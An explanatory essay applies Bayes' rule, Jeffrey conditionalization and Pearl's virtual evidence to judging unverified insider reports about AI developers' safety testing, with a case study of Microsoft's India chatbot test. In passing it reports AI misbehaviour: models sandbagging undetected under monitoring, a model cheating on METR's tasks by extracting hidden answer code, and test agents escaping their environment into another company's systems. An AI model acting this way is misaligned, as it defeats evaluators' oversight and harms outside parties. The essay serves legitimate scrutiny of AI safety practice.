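# How to update beliefs about an AI developer's safety testing when an insider's report cannot be verified

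## What an outside observer can and cannot know

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their most capable models before release. They check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon, and whether it deceives people or gets around restrictions. They publish an account of the results, but almost nobody outside the company can compare that account with the company's records, so the public largely has to trust the developer.

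An insider report is a claim by a current or former employee about what happened inside a developer, made to the press, the public or an authority. The insider reports considered here allege that the developer skipped or shortened a safety test or review, or ran it on the wrong model, contrary to what it had said or promised.

An outside observer is anyone who must judge a developer without access to its records or staff, such as a citizen, journalist, investor or legislator. In the simplest case, a developer announces that it tested a new model, but an employee tells a newspaper that the team ran out of time and never finished one of the tests. The developer denies this and does not release the test logs. Waiting for the logs is a poor option for the observer, because they may never be released and a legislator, for example, has to vote in the meantime.

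### Three propositions

Readers tend to merge three propositions that need separate treatment:

- R: an employee has reported that the developer skipped the test.
- L: the developer did skip the test, so the lapse is real.
- U: the developer's safety testing is generally unreliable.

R is close to certain, since the interview is in print. If the source is anonymous, the observer also has to trust the newspaper that the employee exists and works at the company, but that is usually a small doubt compared with the others. L is what the employee and the company dispute. U is a much broader claim about many tests on many models. L does not establish U, because a careful developer can botch one test. Disproving L would not rule out U either, because a sloppy developer may have run this test well.

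Critics of a company often jump from an employee's complaint to the conclusion that nobody can trust its testing. Its defenders also reason too quickly when they disregard the complaint entirely because nobody has proved the allegation.

### What developers publish

The main public document is the system card, a long report released with a model that describes the developer's safety tests and their results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a current example, covers harmful requests, attempts to trick the model out of its refusals, cyber capability and alignment (whether the model acts as its developer intends), among other topics. It also reports a result unfavorable to OpenAI. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected.

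Still, OpenAI produced much of this evidence itself, and an outsider sees the scores without the runs behind them. On 22 September 2026, nineteen days after release, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of how models handle health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. This looks like an ordinary mistake, and OpenAI deserves credit for recording it in the card's change log. But anyone who read the card on 10 September saw figures from a faulty run and had no obvious way to tell.

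An outside observer may also not know which version of a model the developer tested. A model changes throughout training, and developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints or snapshots. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's card for that model on a check for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. Anthropic drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from a mixture that included two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one. This is a sensible method, and Anthropic described it openly, but it means that "Anthropic tested Opus 4.6" can refer to several versions of the model. If an employee says the company tested the wrong version and the company says it tested the model, both may be describing the same tests accurately.

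Some system cards contain nothing about safety tests. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the system card for v3.2, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, did not mention any safety evaluations before release. The newsletter acknowledged that outsiders could not know whether DeepSeek had skipped the evaluations or run them without publishing the results.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets a reader work out whether the company softened or withheld a negative finding. An allegation about a rushed test concerns these same details.

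### What outside evaluators see

Developers also invite outside organisations to test their models, but these tests mostly can't settle the dispute. According to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, outside evaluators have typically tested checkpoints through an API, an interface that lets them send a model prompts and receive its answers. This is a good way to learn what a model does, but it doesn't show whether the developer's own staff finished their tests.

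Not all of these evaluators test the model that the public later gets, either. *Scheming research* lists the assessments by Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own goals. Apollo examined an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, a near-final checkpoint of GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and a representative final checkpoint of GPT-5.5 in April 2026. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

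Even an evaluator with access to the final model can be unsure what its test measured. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do on their own, tried to estimate the length of software tasks, in human working time, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model cheated often, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. After such an exercise, a tester could believe that nobody had properly tested the model, while a manager recorded the test as complete.

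Developers also influence what evaluators publish. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wrote that the review changed none of its conclusions. But it added that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should therefore not treat the evaluation as robust oversight. In an earlier review of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, METR (2025) removed a reference to differences between a published OpenAI paper and its draft, because OpenAI considers such drafts confidential. The edit was small, but someone checking an insider's report would want to know about changes between a draft and the published version.

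Outside evaluators' access has since widened far beyond an API. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, afterwards promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive, depending on the work: checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation, and conversations with the staff responsible.

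Outside assessors have less access than an OpenAI employee. A critic quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team without being pre-approved by OpenAI, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that no standards for such arrangements exist yet.

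For an insider report, the terms on publication matter most. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by thezvi, quotes Apollo's terms, which bar it from publishing information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish the finding independently. Suppose an OpenAI tester tells Apollo's team that her group skipped a test. If OpenAI will not attest to that and Apollo finds no other proof, the public learns at most that OpenAI declined an attestation. The post also observes that none of the four assessments is tasked with checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the check that would reveal a lapse.

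All this material is valuable, but it bears mainly on U. A developer that publishes awkward findings and corrects its errors gives some reason to think well of its testing in general. For example, OpenAI detected GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour and shared the incidents, and METR took that as a good sign about some of the company's safety practices. L is narrower, and settling it takes specific evidence, such as the dated log of one test run, the identity of the checkpoint and the exact wording of the developer's promise. A good record on other tests is a poor substitute. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of a test. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit conclusion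 can become misleading within days or weeks. They grade audits on a four-level scale, and only at the top level could an auditor rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the top two levels not yet feasible.

So unless a court or regulator forces the records open, the observer will probably have to reason about L from the report itself.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

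The prior is the probability that the observer gives to a claim before taking new evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.10 is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then a single multiplication:

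posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence (R) is if the claim (L) is true than if it is false. Here, it is the probability that an employee would make this report if the lapse is real, divided by the probability that an employee would make it if it is not real.

Suppose, for illustration, that the observer's prior for the lapse is 0.10, and that such a report is ten times more likely if the lapse is real than if it is not. The odds then go from 1 to 9 to 10 to 9, so the posterior is 10/19, or about 0.53. If the report is only three times more likely, the odds become 3 to 9 and the posterior is 0.25.

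Counting cases gives the same answer and may be easier to trust. Imagine 1,000 model releases, of which 100 involved a lapse. An employee reports the lapse in 20 of those 100. The 900 releases without a lapse produce another 18 reports, because somebody misunderstood or bore a grudge. So 20 of the 38 reports are true, which is 0.53 again. If those 900 releases had produced 60 reports, only 20 of 80 would be true, which is the 0.25. Four out of five lapses go unreported in both cases, but this doesn't affect how much a report should change the observer's belief, because the reporting rates with and without a lapse enter the calculation only as a ratio.

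The prior matters as much as the ratio. With a likelihood ratio of 10, a reader who began at 0.02 ends at about 0.17, and a reader who began at 0.30 ends at about 0.81. These two could agree entirely about the employee and still disagree about the news because they began with different opinions of the developer. The published cards and outside evaluations are a fair basis for a prior, though they rarely settle the ratio.

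### What "unverified" means

Newspapers and companies often call an insider report "unverified", meaning that checking has not confirmed it. Showing that the report is false would take evidence against the lapse. For the report to be no evidence at all, its likelihood ratio would have to be exactly 1, which means employees would be equally likely to allege a skipped test whether or not the developer had run it properly. That is hard to defend as a general assumption about people who were in a position to see the test, though it may be close to true in some cases, such as when a reporter has contacted so many former staff that someone was bound to complain whatever had happened.

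The observer can treat the lack of confirmation as evidence and apply the same rule to it. If a journalist obtained the logs and found the test complete, the probability of a lapse should fall sharply. If nobody could get the logs, the lack of confirmation was equally likely whether or not there was a lapse, so the probability stays at 0.53. Likewise, a company's bare denial adds little if the company would deny the story whether or not it was true.

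How much an insider's report should change an observer's beliefs depends on the ratio of how likely the report would be if the developer had skipped the test to how likely it would be if the developer had done it. A detailed, alarmed account is what one would expect after a skipped test, but it could also arise without a lapse. The employee might have watched one run fail without knowing that another team repeated it on a later checkpoint, or might have mistaken a planned schedule change for a broken promise. The chance of such a false alarm depends on source reliability, the probability that a source's statements depend on the facts through both access and honesty. An employee with good access and no ulterior motive would seldom make such a report if the developer had done the test.

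The step from L to U needs its own likelihood ratio. Suppose, again for illustration, that the observer gives a 0.20 probability to the developer's testing being generally unreliable, and that an unreliable developer would have a lapse like this one with probability 0.30 and a reliable developer with probability 0.05. (Together these give the prior of 0.10 for the lapse.) Proof of the lapse would then have a likelihood ratio of 6, turning odds of 1 to 4 into 6 to 4. This would raise the probability of U to 0.60, leaving a 0.40 chance that the developer's testing is generally sound. An observer who gives the lapse a probability of only 0.53 must keep the probability of U well below 0.60. Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating on something that has become more probable without becoming certain, determines how far below.

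## A constructed case: one anonymous tester and no documents

In this invented case, a developer releases a model and says it ran its full cyberattack test on the released version. A week later, a newspaper quotes an anonymous tester who says the test log has no record of a run on that version. The developer denies the story and keeps the log private, and nobody else comes forward. All numbers in this case are illustrative.

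The observer has to keep track of three propositions:

- E: the log shows no run on the released model.
- L: a lapse happened.
- G: the developer generally runs the tests it claims to run.

U is the claim that the developer's testing is generally unreliable. G is roughly the opposite, so the earlier 0.20 for U becomes a prior of 0.80 for G. The prior for L stays at 0.10. E is new, and it matters because the tester described a gap in a log, which is narrower than a lapse.

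If the log has a gap (E), the observer puts the probability of a lapse (L) at 0.90 rather than 1, because another team may have run the test on its own machines and recorded it elsewhere. If the log is complete, the observer puts the probability of a lapse at 0.05 rather than 0, because the team may still have cut the run short. Together with the prior for L, these figures fix the prior for E at 1/17, or about 0.059.

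Out of 1,700 releases, 100 have no run in the log, and 90 of those involve a lapse. The other 1,600 have a run in the log, and 80 of those also involve a lapse. In total, 170 releases, or one in ten, involve a lapse, and the log looks normal for nearly half of them.

### Why the observer can't simply condition on the log

In ordinary Bayesian conditioning, an observer who learns E replaces the old probability of L with P(L|E), the probability of L given E. Here that would raise the probability of the lapse from 0.10 to 0.90 based on one newspaper interview.

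This observer does not meet one of the rule's conditions. Rescorla (2016) quotes a standard formulation by the philosopher John Earman, in which a person must have learned E for sure, and E must be the strongest thing the person learned. The observer never saw the log, and has learned for sure only that a newspaper quoted a tester.

Conditioning on E would also be hard to undo, because it gives E a probability of 1, which no later conditioning can lower. If the developer published the log a month later and the run was in it, an observer who had conditioned on E would have no way to incorporate the correction.

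### Jeffrey's rule

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked on this problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his best-known example, a person looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight and comes away thinking that it is probably green but possibly blue. No statement about the cloth has become certain for her. Jeffrey called his account of such changes "probability kinematics", though most authors now call the rule Jeffrey conditionalization. According to *The kinematics of belief and desire*, he regarded this account as one of his two most important contributions to philosophy.

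Write q for the observer's new probability that the log shows no run, and P′ for her probabilities after reading the story. The rule is then

P′(L) = P(L|E) × q + P(L|not-E) × (1 − q)

This is a weighted average of her probability of a lapse if she knew the log had no run and her probability if she knew it had one. Suppose the tester's account raises her probability of E from 0.059 to 0.40. Then P′(L) = 0.90 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.39. Her probability of a lapse is now almost four times what it was before the report, but it is still more likely that no lapse happened.

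The formula uses the old values of P(L|E) and P(L|not-E), which is valid only if the story has not changed them, a condition called rigidity. In the tester's case, rigidity allows the story to change the observer's mind about what is in the log, but not about what a missing run would imply.

### From one lapse to the developer's testing in general

The observer can apply the same rule again to get from L to G. If she knew that the lapse had happened, her confidence in the developer's testing would be 0.40, the counterpart of the 0.60 for U worked out earlier. If she knew that it had not happened, her confidence would be 0.844. (The weighted average of the two has to return her prior: 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.844 = 0.80.) With the lapse at 0.39, the result is

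P′(G) = 0.39 × 0.40 + 0.61 × 0.844 = 0.67

One anonymous report lowers her confidence from 0.80 to 0.67. Treating the allegation as proved would lower it to 0.40, and dismissing it as unconfirmed would leave it at 0.80. We can now answer the earlier question about an observer who gives the lapse a probability of 0.53. By the same calculation, her probability for U should be about 0.39, well below 0.60.

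This second step assumes that the log affects G only through L. Someone who thinks a company with gaps in its logs is probably careless about other things, whether or not it ran this test, should lower G somewhat further.

The choice of 0.40 for q was arbitrary, so it is worth seeing how much depends on it.

| Probability that the log shows no run (q) | Probability of a lapse | Confidence in the developer's testing |
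|---|---|---|
| 0 (the log shows a run) | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| 0.059 (before the report) | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1 (the log shows no run) | 0.90 | 0.44 |

Each increase of 0.1 in q lowers confidence in the developer by just under four percentage points. If one observer sets q at 0.20 and another sets it at 0.60, their probabilities for G are about 0.75 and 0.60, only 15 points apart. They differ less about G than about the tester because a missing run is imperfect evidence of a lapse, and a lapse is imperfect evidence of bad testing.

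The table also shows how much the developer could gain by publishing a log that includes the run. Before the story, publication would have raised confidence only from 0.80 to 0.82, which is hardly worth the effort. After the story, it would raise confidence from 0.67 to 0.82.

### The same report as a likelihood ratio

The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed a different way to account for uncertain evidence, which he calls virtual evidence in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). The observer gives the tester's report a likelihood ratio and multiplies the odds on E by it, instead of choosing a new probability for E.

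The prior odds on E are 1 to 16. A probability of 0.40 is odds of 2 to 3, which is the prior odds multiplied by a ratio of 32/3, or about 10.7. An observer who starts from a ratio of 10.7 therefore puts E at 0.40, and the rest of the calculation is unchanged, with the lapse at 0.39 and G at 0.67. For a single report, anyone can translate one method into the other this way.

The report changes the odds less for propositions further from the log. The odds on E rise by a factor of 10.7 and the odds on L by about 5.8, while the odds on G fall by roughly half, from 4 to 1 to about 2 to 1. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, ask what guarantees there are on how far a single revision can change a person's beliefs. For virtual evidence on one proposition, one guarantee is that no other proposition's odds can move by a factor greater than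 the ratio. An observer who accepts that a report deserves a ratio of 3 can't consistently let it triple the odds on a lapse and also cut the odds on the developer's good faith by a factor of ten.

The two methods can give very different answers when applied to the same words, although they agree once someone has translated between them. *The Mathematics of Changing One's Mind* (Jacobs, 2019) gives a medical example. One person in a hundred has a disease. A test comes out positive for 90% of people who have it and 5% of people who don't. Somebody reads the result in poor light and is 80% sure that it is positive. If 80% is the new probability of a positive result, Jeffrey's rule puts the probability of disease at about 12%. If 80% describes only the strength of the evidence from the glimpse, as odds of 4 to 1 in favour of "positive", Pearl's method puts it at about 3%, because a positive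 result was improbable to begin with.

Newspaper readers face the same ambiguity. Suppose the editor says the paper is "80 percent sure" of its tester. This could mean that, after weighing everything, the paper thinks there is a 0.80 chance that the log shows no run. A reader who adopts that figure puts the lapse at 0.73 and G at 0.52. But the editor might mean that a source like this one is right about such things four times out of five. That is a ratio of 4, which puts E at only 0.20, the lapse at 0.22 and G at 0.75. Goldszmidt and Pearl, in *Reasoning With Qualitative Probabilities Can Be Tractable*, call a report of the editor's overall conclusion "all things considered." According to Jacobs, they call a report of evidential strength alone "nothing else considered."

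Researchers have been slow to say which method people should use. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) reports that most earlier comparisons don't recommend either method, and Jacobs and Stein were still trying to clarify how the two are related in *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023). Jacobs suggests, though he admits this is vague, that Jeffrey's rule suits correction, where a person adjusts to a new state of affairs, and that Pearl's suits improvement, where a person adds evidence to what she already believed.

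It is enough to settle the tester's case, though. A legislator with no opinion of her own might ask an adviser who has read everything she has read, and adopt the adviser's probability for E. Jeffrey's rule handles that kind of replacement well. The tester, however, contributes one piece of evidence that the observer has to combine with existing beliefs, so a ratio is the more natural way to enter it.

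### A second tester

Suppose a second tester contacts the newspaper with the same claim. She works on another team, read the log herself and has never spoken to the first tester. Their reports are independent, meaning that if we already knew the truth about the log, learning of one report would not change the probability of the other.

Two people who separately read the same log are better evidence than one, so the second report should raise the probability of E. It won't if the observer thinks "an anonymous report of this kind makes me 40% sure" and sets q to 0.40 again, because E is already at 0.40. If the observer instead applies the ratio of 10.7 a second time, the odds on E go from 2:3 to about 7:1, a probability of 0.88. The probability of the lapse rises to 0.80, and confidence in the developer's testing falls to 0.49.

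When reports conflict, setting a new probability after each one also makes the result depend on their order. Suppose the second tester says that the run is in the log after all, and this brings an observer who was at 0.40 down to 0.10. Another observer, who hears the same evidence in the opposite order and uses the same two settings, goes to 0.10 first and finishes at 0.40. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* says that the later evidence "overwrites" the earlier. Using ratios avoids this problem. The first tester's ratio is 10.7 and the second's is 1/6, and multiplying the starting odds by both gives a probability of 0.10 in either order.

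Updates commute if they give the same result in any order. In *Updating Subjective Probability* (1982), Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell worked out when Jeffrey's updates commute and showed that in general they don't. Philosophers have since argued about whether this is a defect in Jeffrey's rule.

Hartry Field had already offered a repair in *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978). He described an experience by a number for its strength, instead of by the probability the person ends up with. His number is in effect the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so the order of experiences doesn't affect the final result. Daniel Garber objected in 1980 that, on Field's version, someone who keeps glancing at the same cloth in the same light will become nearly certain of its colour without learning anything new.

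Garber's objection matters when a story spreads. If the first tester repeats her account to three more newspapers, an observer who applies the ratio of 10.7 each time will put E above 0.99, although nobody has looked at the log again. I would still use ratios, but I take this as a warning about how people use them.

A repetition should get a ratio close to 1, because a tester who has told her story once would probably tell it again whatever the log shows. When sources have partly relied on each other, each additional source should get a ratio between 1 and the full ratio.

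Frank Döring argued in *Why Bayesian Psychology Is Incomplete* (1999) that the order effect can be strong enough to call for changes of belief that Jeffrey's rule can't explain as responses to evidence, and that Field's version avoids the effect but fails as an account of learning. Marc Lange defended Jeffrey in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective by Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (2000), arguing that swapping two values of q is not the same as having the same two experiences in the opposite order. A report that moves someone from 0.059 to 0.40 is strong evidence and one that leaves someone at 0.40 is no evidence, so ending at the same value doesn't make them the same report.

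Carl Wagner made this precise in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002). He proposed that two people learn the same thing when their odds change by the same factor, and showed that Jeffrey's updates then give the same result in either order. Lange and Wagner seem to be right about the tester's case. The 0.40 depends on the observer's earlier beliefs as well as the first report, so the observer can carry over only the ratio to the second tester, provided that the second tester is as well placed and as honest as the first.

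### When rigidity fails

Ratios alone do not remove a problem that Jonathan Weisberg raised in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009). He argued that Jeffrey's rule can't both commute and respect holism, the idea that the force of any evidence depends on background beliefs. The difficulty comes from rigidity, and the tester's case shows how.

Suppose the observer learns, a week after the story, that the tester had no access to the log. Her confidence in E should drop back to about 0.059, because the tester could not have known what the log contained. But before the story, the tester's access had no bearing on what was in the log, so the two were probabilistically independent. A rigid update on E preserves that independence, so under the rule, learning that the tester had no access leaves her confidence at 0.40.

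The practical remedy is for an observer to write down her prior and the ratio for each report, not just the running total. She can then remove the tester's 10.7 and multiply again, which she couldn't do if she remembered only that she was "about 40% sure."

Rigidity also fails when the act of reporting is itself evidence about the company. A tester who trusted the developer's internal complaints process would probably have used it before calling a newspaper. Her call may therefore be evidence that the process doesn't work, and a company that ignores complaints may well skip other tests too. In that case, the story lowers confidence in the developer even if this particular run took place. If it lowers P(G|L) from 0.40 to 0.35 and P(G|not-L) from 0.844 to 0.78, with P(L) still at 0.39, then P(G) falls to 0.61 instead of 0.67.

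The story may also justify raising P(L|E), the conditional probability of a lapse, above 0.90. A tester who noticed a missing entry and knew of an innocent explanation would have had little reason to call a journalist, so her call makes an innocent explanation less likely.

An observer can deal with this by considering four cases instead of only E and not-E, according to whether the log shows a run and whether the complaints process works. She then assigns a new probability to each case and takes the weighted average of all four. This takes more work, but it keeps the evidence about the company's culture separate from the evidence about the log and stops her from counting either twice.

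Ordinary people may handle rigidity reasonably well without these formal tools. In *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, Zhao and Osherson asked participants for probabilities in Jeffrey's candlelight example and two other scenarios, one where fixed conditional probabilities seemed justified and one where they did not. The participants' answers roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle. This is only mildly reassuring because the scenarios were far simpler than a dispute between a company and an anonymous employee.

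### Where the 0.40 comes from

A more basic objection to Jeffrey's rule is that it does not determine q. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning*, a post on a philosopher's blog, contrasts the rule with the traditional picture, in which each experience comes with a proposition that any rational person should condition on. Under Jeffrey's rule, one reader of the newspaper could set q to 0.05 and another to 0.95, and both would be following the rule.

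The observer can instead condition on R, the fact that the source said so. Ordinary conditioning applies because the observer is certain of R. It requires the reporting rates with and without a missing run.

If testers on the 1,700 releases report a missing run in 32 of the 100 where the run is missing and in 48 of the 1,600 where it is not, the reporting rates are 32% and 3%, a ratio of 10.7. Of the 80 reports, 32 are accurate, so the probability of E given the report is 0.40. About 29 of the accurate reports and two or three of the mistaken ones involve lapses, so the probability of a lapse given the report is about 31 in 80, or 0.39. These are the same figures as before, but 0.40 is now calculated instead of assumed.

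This agreement is expected, because Diaconis and Zabell showed that, under a mild condition, ordinary conditioning in a larger set of possibilities can reproduce a Jeffrey update. A commenter in the forum thread *Are there any other detailed descriptions of what a “Jeffrey update” might look like* describes Jeffrey's approach as "Bayesianism at a distance", as if one were watching a Bayesian reason without recording every detail she used. This fairly describes how people read a long interview. The tester's tone, her technical vocabulary and the paper's past accuracy all affect readers, who could not afterwards list every influence or give each a probability.

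Conditioning on R still requires judgement, since somebody has to estimate the 32% and the 3%. But reporting rates are easier to argue about than a bare 0.40. A critic can ask how many testers had access to the log or how often employees misread such records, and records of investigated allegations in other industries give a rough idea of how often complaints turn out to be right.

When conditioning on R, the observer must also consider how the story reached her. *Updating Probabilities* (Grunwald and Halpern, 2003) examines why updating can go wrong when people ignore the process that produced their evidence. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, the answer depends on how the host chooses which door to open. Suppose the journalist got the same quotation by telephoning 30 testers, each with an independent 3% chance of wrongly reporting a missing run. There is about a 60% chance that at least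 one would do so, and at least one would almost certainly report a run that really was missing, so the ratio falls from 10.7 to about 1.7. A reader who knows only that somebody complained should then put E at about 0.09 and the lapse at 0.13.

Although all this takes a lot of judgement, an observer with sensible reporting rates should expect to decide at least as well by using the tester's report as by ignoring it. *The Value of Uncertain Evidence* supports this by taking the classic result that free evidence never has negative expected value for a rational decision-maker and extending it to uncertain evidence entered by Pearl's method. The extended result requires that the possible pieces of evidence form a partition, so that exactly one of them will occur. It also measures expected value by the observer's own prior, so it does not protect an observer whose reporting rates are badly wrong.

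### Ranges instead of single numbers

The observer can also respond to the input problem by using a range for q, because the evidence doesn't support a single value. If the new probability of E is between 0.20 and 0.60, the probability of the lapse rises from 0.22 at the low end to 0.56 at the high end, and confidence in the developer's testing falls from about 0.75 to 0.60.

This is more honest than a bare 0.67, but the observer also needs to defend the ends of the range. Values of 0.20 and 0.60 for q correspond to likelihood ratios of 4 and 24, so she is claiming that the report is at least four times and at most 24 times as likely if the run is missing as if it is not. She may be able to defend the lower figure but not the upper one. If she rules out no value above her prior, q runs from 0.059 to 1 and G from 0.80 to 0.44, which is too wide to help with most decisions.

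Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a more radical alternative, the theory of belief functions. It would let the observer commit 0.40 to "the log shows no run" and leave the other 0.60 uncommitted, instead of assigning it to "the log shows a run". This has some appeal because an unconvincing anonymous report is not evidence that the test took place. But Pearl found in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* that the method has trouble with conditional sentences, and that the usual ways of encoding if-then rules lead to counterintuitive conclusions when the rules are chained together. The tester's case depends on such a chain, from a missing run to a probable lapse and from a lapse to probable unreliability, so ordinary probabilities with a range for q look safer here.

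The width of the range matters only if the decision threshold falls inside it. Suppose a legislator would vote for an outside audit if her confidence in the developer's testing were below 0.78. The whole range from 0.60 to 0.75 is below that, so she can vote for the audit without settling how far to trust the tester. If her threshold were 0.50, the whole range would be above it, and she could vote against the audit without settling that question. But if her threshold were 0.70, her vote would depend on the value of q, and it would be worth her time to find out whether the tester could have seen the log.

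## The GPT-4 test in India and OpenAI's safety board

People who report a lapse have often never seen the records. They heard about it from a colleague, who may have heard about it from somebody else. One well-known insider report about OpenAI reached the public this way. It concerns a chatbot that Microsoft, which has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, tested on users in India in 2022. Microsoft denied a central part of the report and later admitted it, so the case also gives some evidence of how far to trust a company's denial.

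### The chatbot called Sidney

On 23 November 2022, someone complained on Microsoft's support site about "rude" responses from a chatbot called "Sidney". According to Digital Trends, the post became news only in February 2023, after Ben Schmidt, an executive at Nomic, passed it to the writer Gary Marcus. By then Microsoft had added the chatbot to its Bing search engine for a limited set of users, and it was already notorious. Fortune (2023) describes an exchange in which it called itself Sydney and declared its love for Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist. Futurism pointed out that users in India had been complaining about similar behaviour more than two months before the Western launch.

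The complaint is good evidence that a chatbot with that name was giving rude answers, since the user could not have borrowed either detail from Roose's column, which appeared nearly three months later. But the user saw only the chatbot's answers, and rude answers aren't enough to tell which model produced them or whether anyone had approved it.

Microsoft's first public explanation did not help with either point. A spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models". The statement described how the tests began and could be true whatever model was running in 2022, so it did not show that Indian users that year had met only an old and harmless system. Microsoft could have made it just as easily whether or not GPT-4 was in the test, so its likelihood ratio on that question is close to 1.

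### What Kokotajlo saw and what he had heard

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint body for approving new models, the Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft says the board's procedures date to 2021. A model above certain capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", meaning its use in another product.

In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo told the New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained this board's approval for the India test. Kokotajlo was a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign the company's exit agreement at the risk of losing his shares. He said that other people had told him about the missing approval, and he did not claim to have seen the board's records.

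From his own experience, he made the more general claim that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely slowed anything down. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* quotes his broader charge, from the same New York Times story, that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing to be the first there". He was well placed to form that opinion, but no document could prove or disprove it, whereas a single record could settle the second-hand claim about India.

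Each retelling weakens a report, and a simple model with illustrative numbers shows roughly how much. Suppose a member of the board's staff would say "the board never approved it" with probability 0.90 if that is true and 0.05 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 18. Suppose also that a colleague who hears this claim repeats it correctly nine times in ten, and that a colleague who hears that the board did approve the test wrongly reports that it didn't one time in twenty, perhaps by confusing two AI models.

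If there was no approval, the colleague will say so with probability 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.05, or about 0.82. If there was approval, the colleague will wrongly deny it with probability 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.09. The ratio of these probabilities is 8.8, down from 18. The table continues the chain, using the earlier prior of 0.10 for the lapse.

| Who the observer hears it from | Says "no approval" if true | Says "no approval" if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lapse |
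|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board's staff member | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 | 0.67 |
| A colleague | 0.82 | 0.09 | 8.8 | 0.49 |
| Someone the colleague told | 0.74 | 0.13 | 5.8 | 0.39 |
| One person further on | 0.68 | 0.16 | 4.3 | 0.32 |

Retelling weakens the evidence mainly by adding false alarms. After two retellings, a true story still gets through with probability 0.74, but the probability of a false alarm has more than doubled, from 0.05 to 0.13. A careful person at the end of the chain can't undo this. The New York Times could quote Kokotajlo perfectly, and its readers would still have no better evidence than he had unless its reporters checked the facts independently.

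Real chains are probably less reliable than those in the model, because people choose what to repeat. An employee who learns that the board approved a test in the usual way has little reason to mention it to anyone.

An error rate of one in twenty is plausible even for intelligent people repeating a simple fact, since professional reporters make such errors too. Two outlets covered the same recorded testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, in a lawsuit in 2026. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives* reports that she said Sam Altman, the chief executive, was "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said Elon Musk was "creating chaos", which looks like a slip.

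### What a denial is worth

In response to Kokotajlo's claim, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told the New York Times that GPT-4 had not been part of the India tests, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*.

After a third-hand report, an observer might put the probability that the lapse happened at about 0.40. If a company would issue a general denial, such as "we take safety seriously and reject these claims", with probability 0.80 when the lapse is real and 0.95 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is 0.84, and the denial lowers her probability to about 0.36.

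Shaw's denial named a specific model and test, and Microsoft's engineers could have checked it. A guilty company has reason to avoid such a statement, since an email or a departing engineer could expose it. If a company would issue the denial with probability 0.30 when the lapse is real and 0.90 when it is not, the likelihood ratio is one third, and the observer's probability that the lapse is real falls from 0.40 to about 0.18. On these figures, a reader in June 2024 was right to take the denial seriously, even though it was false.

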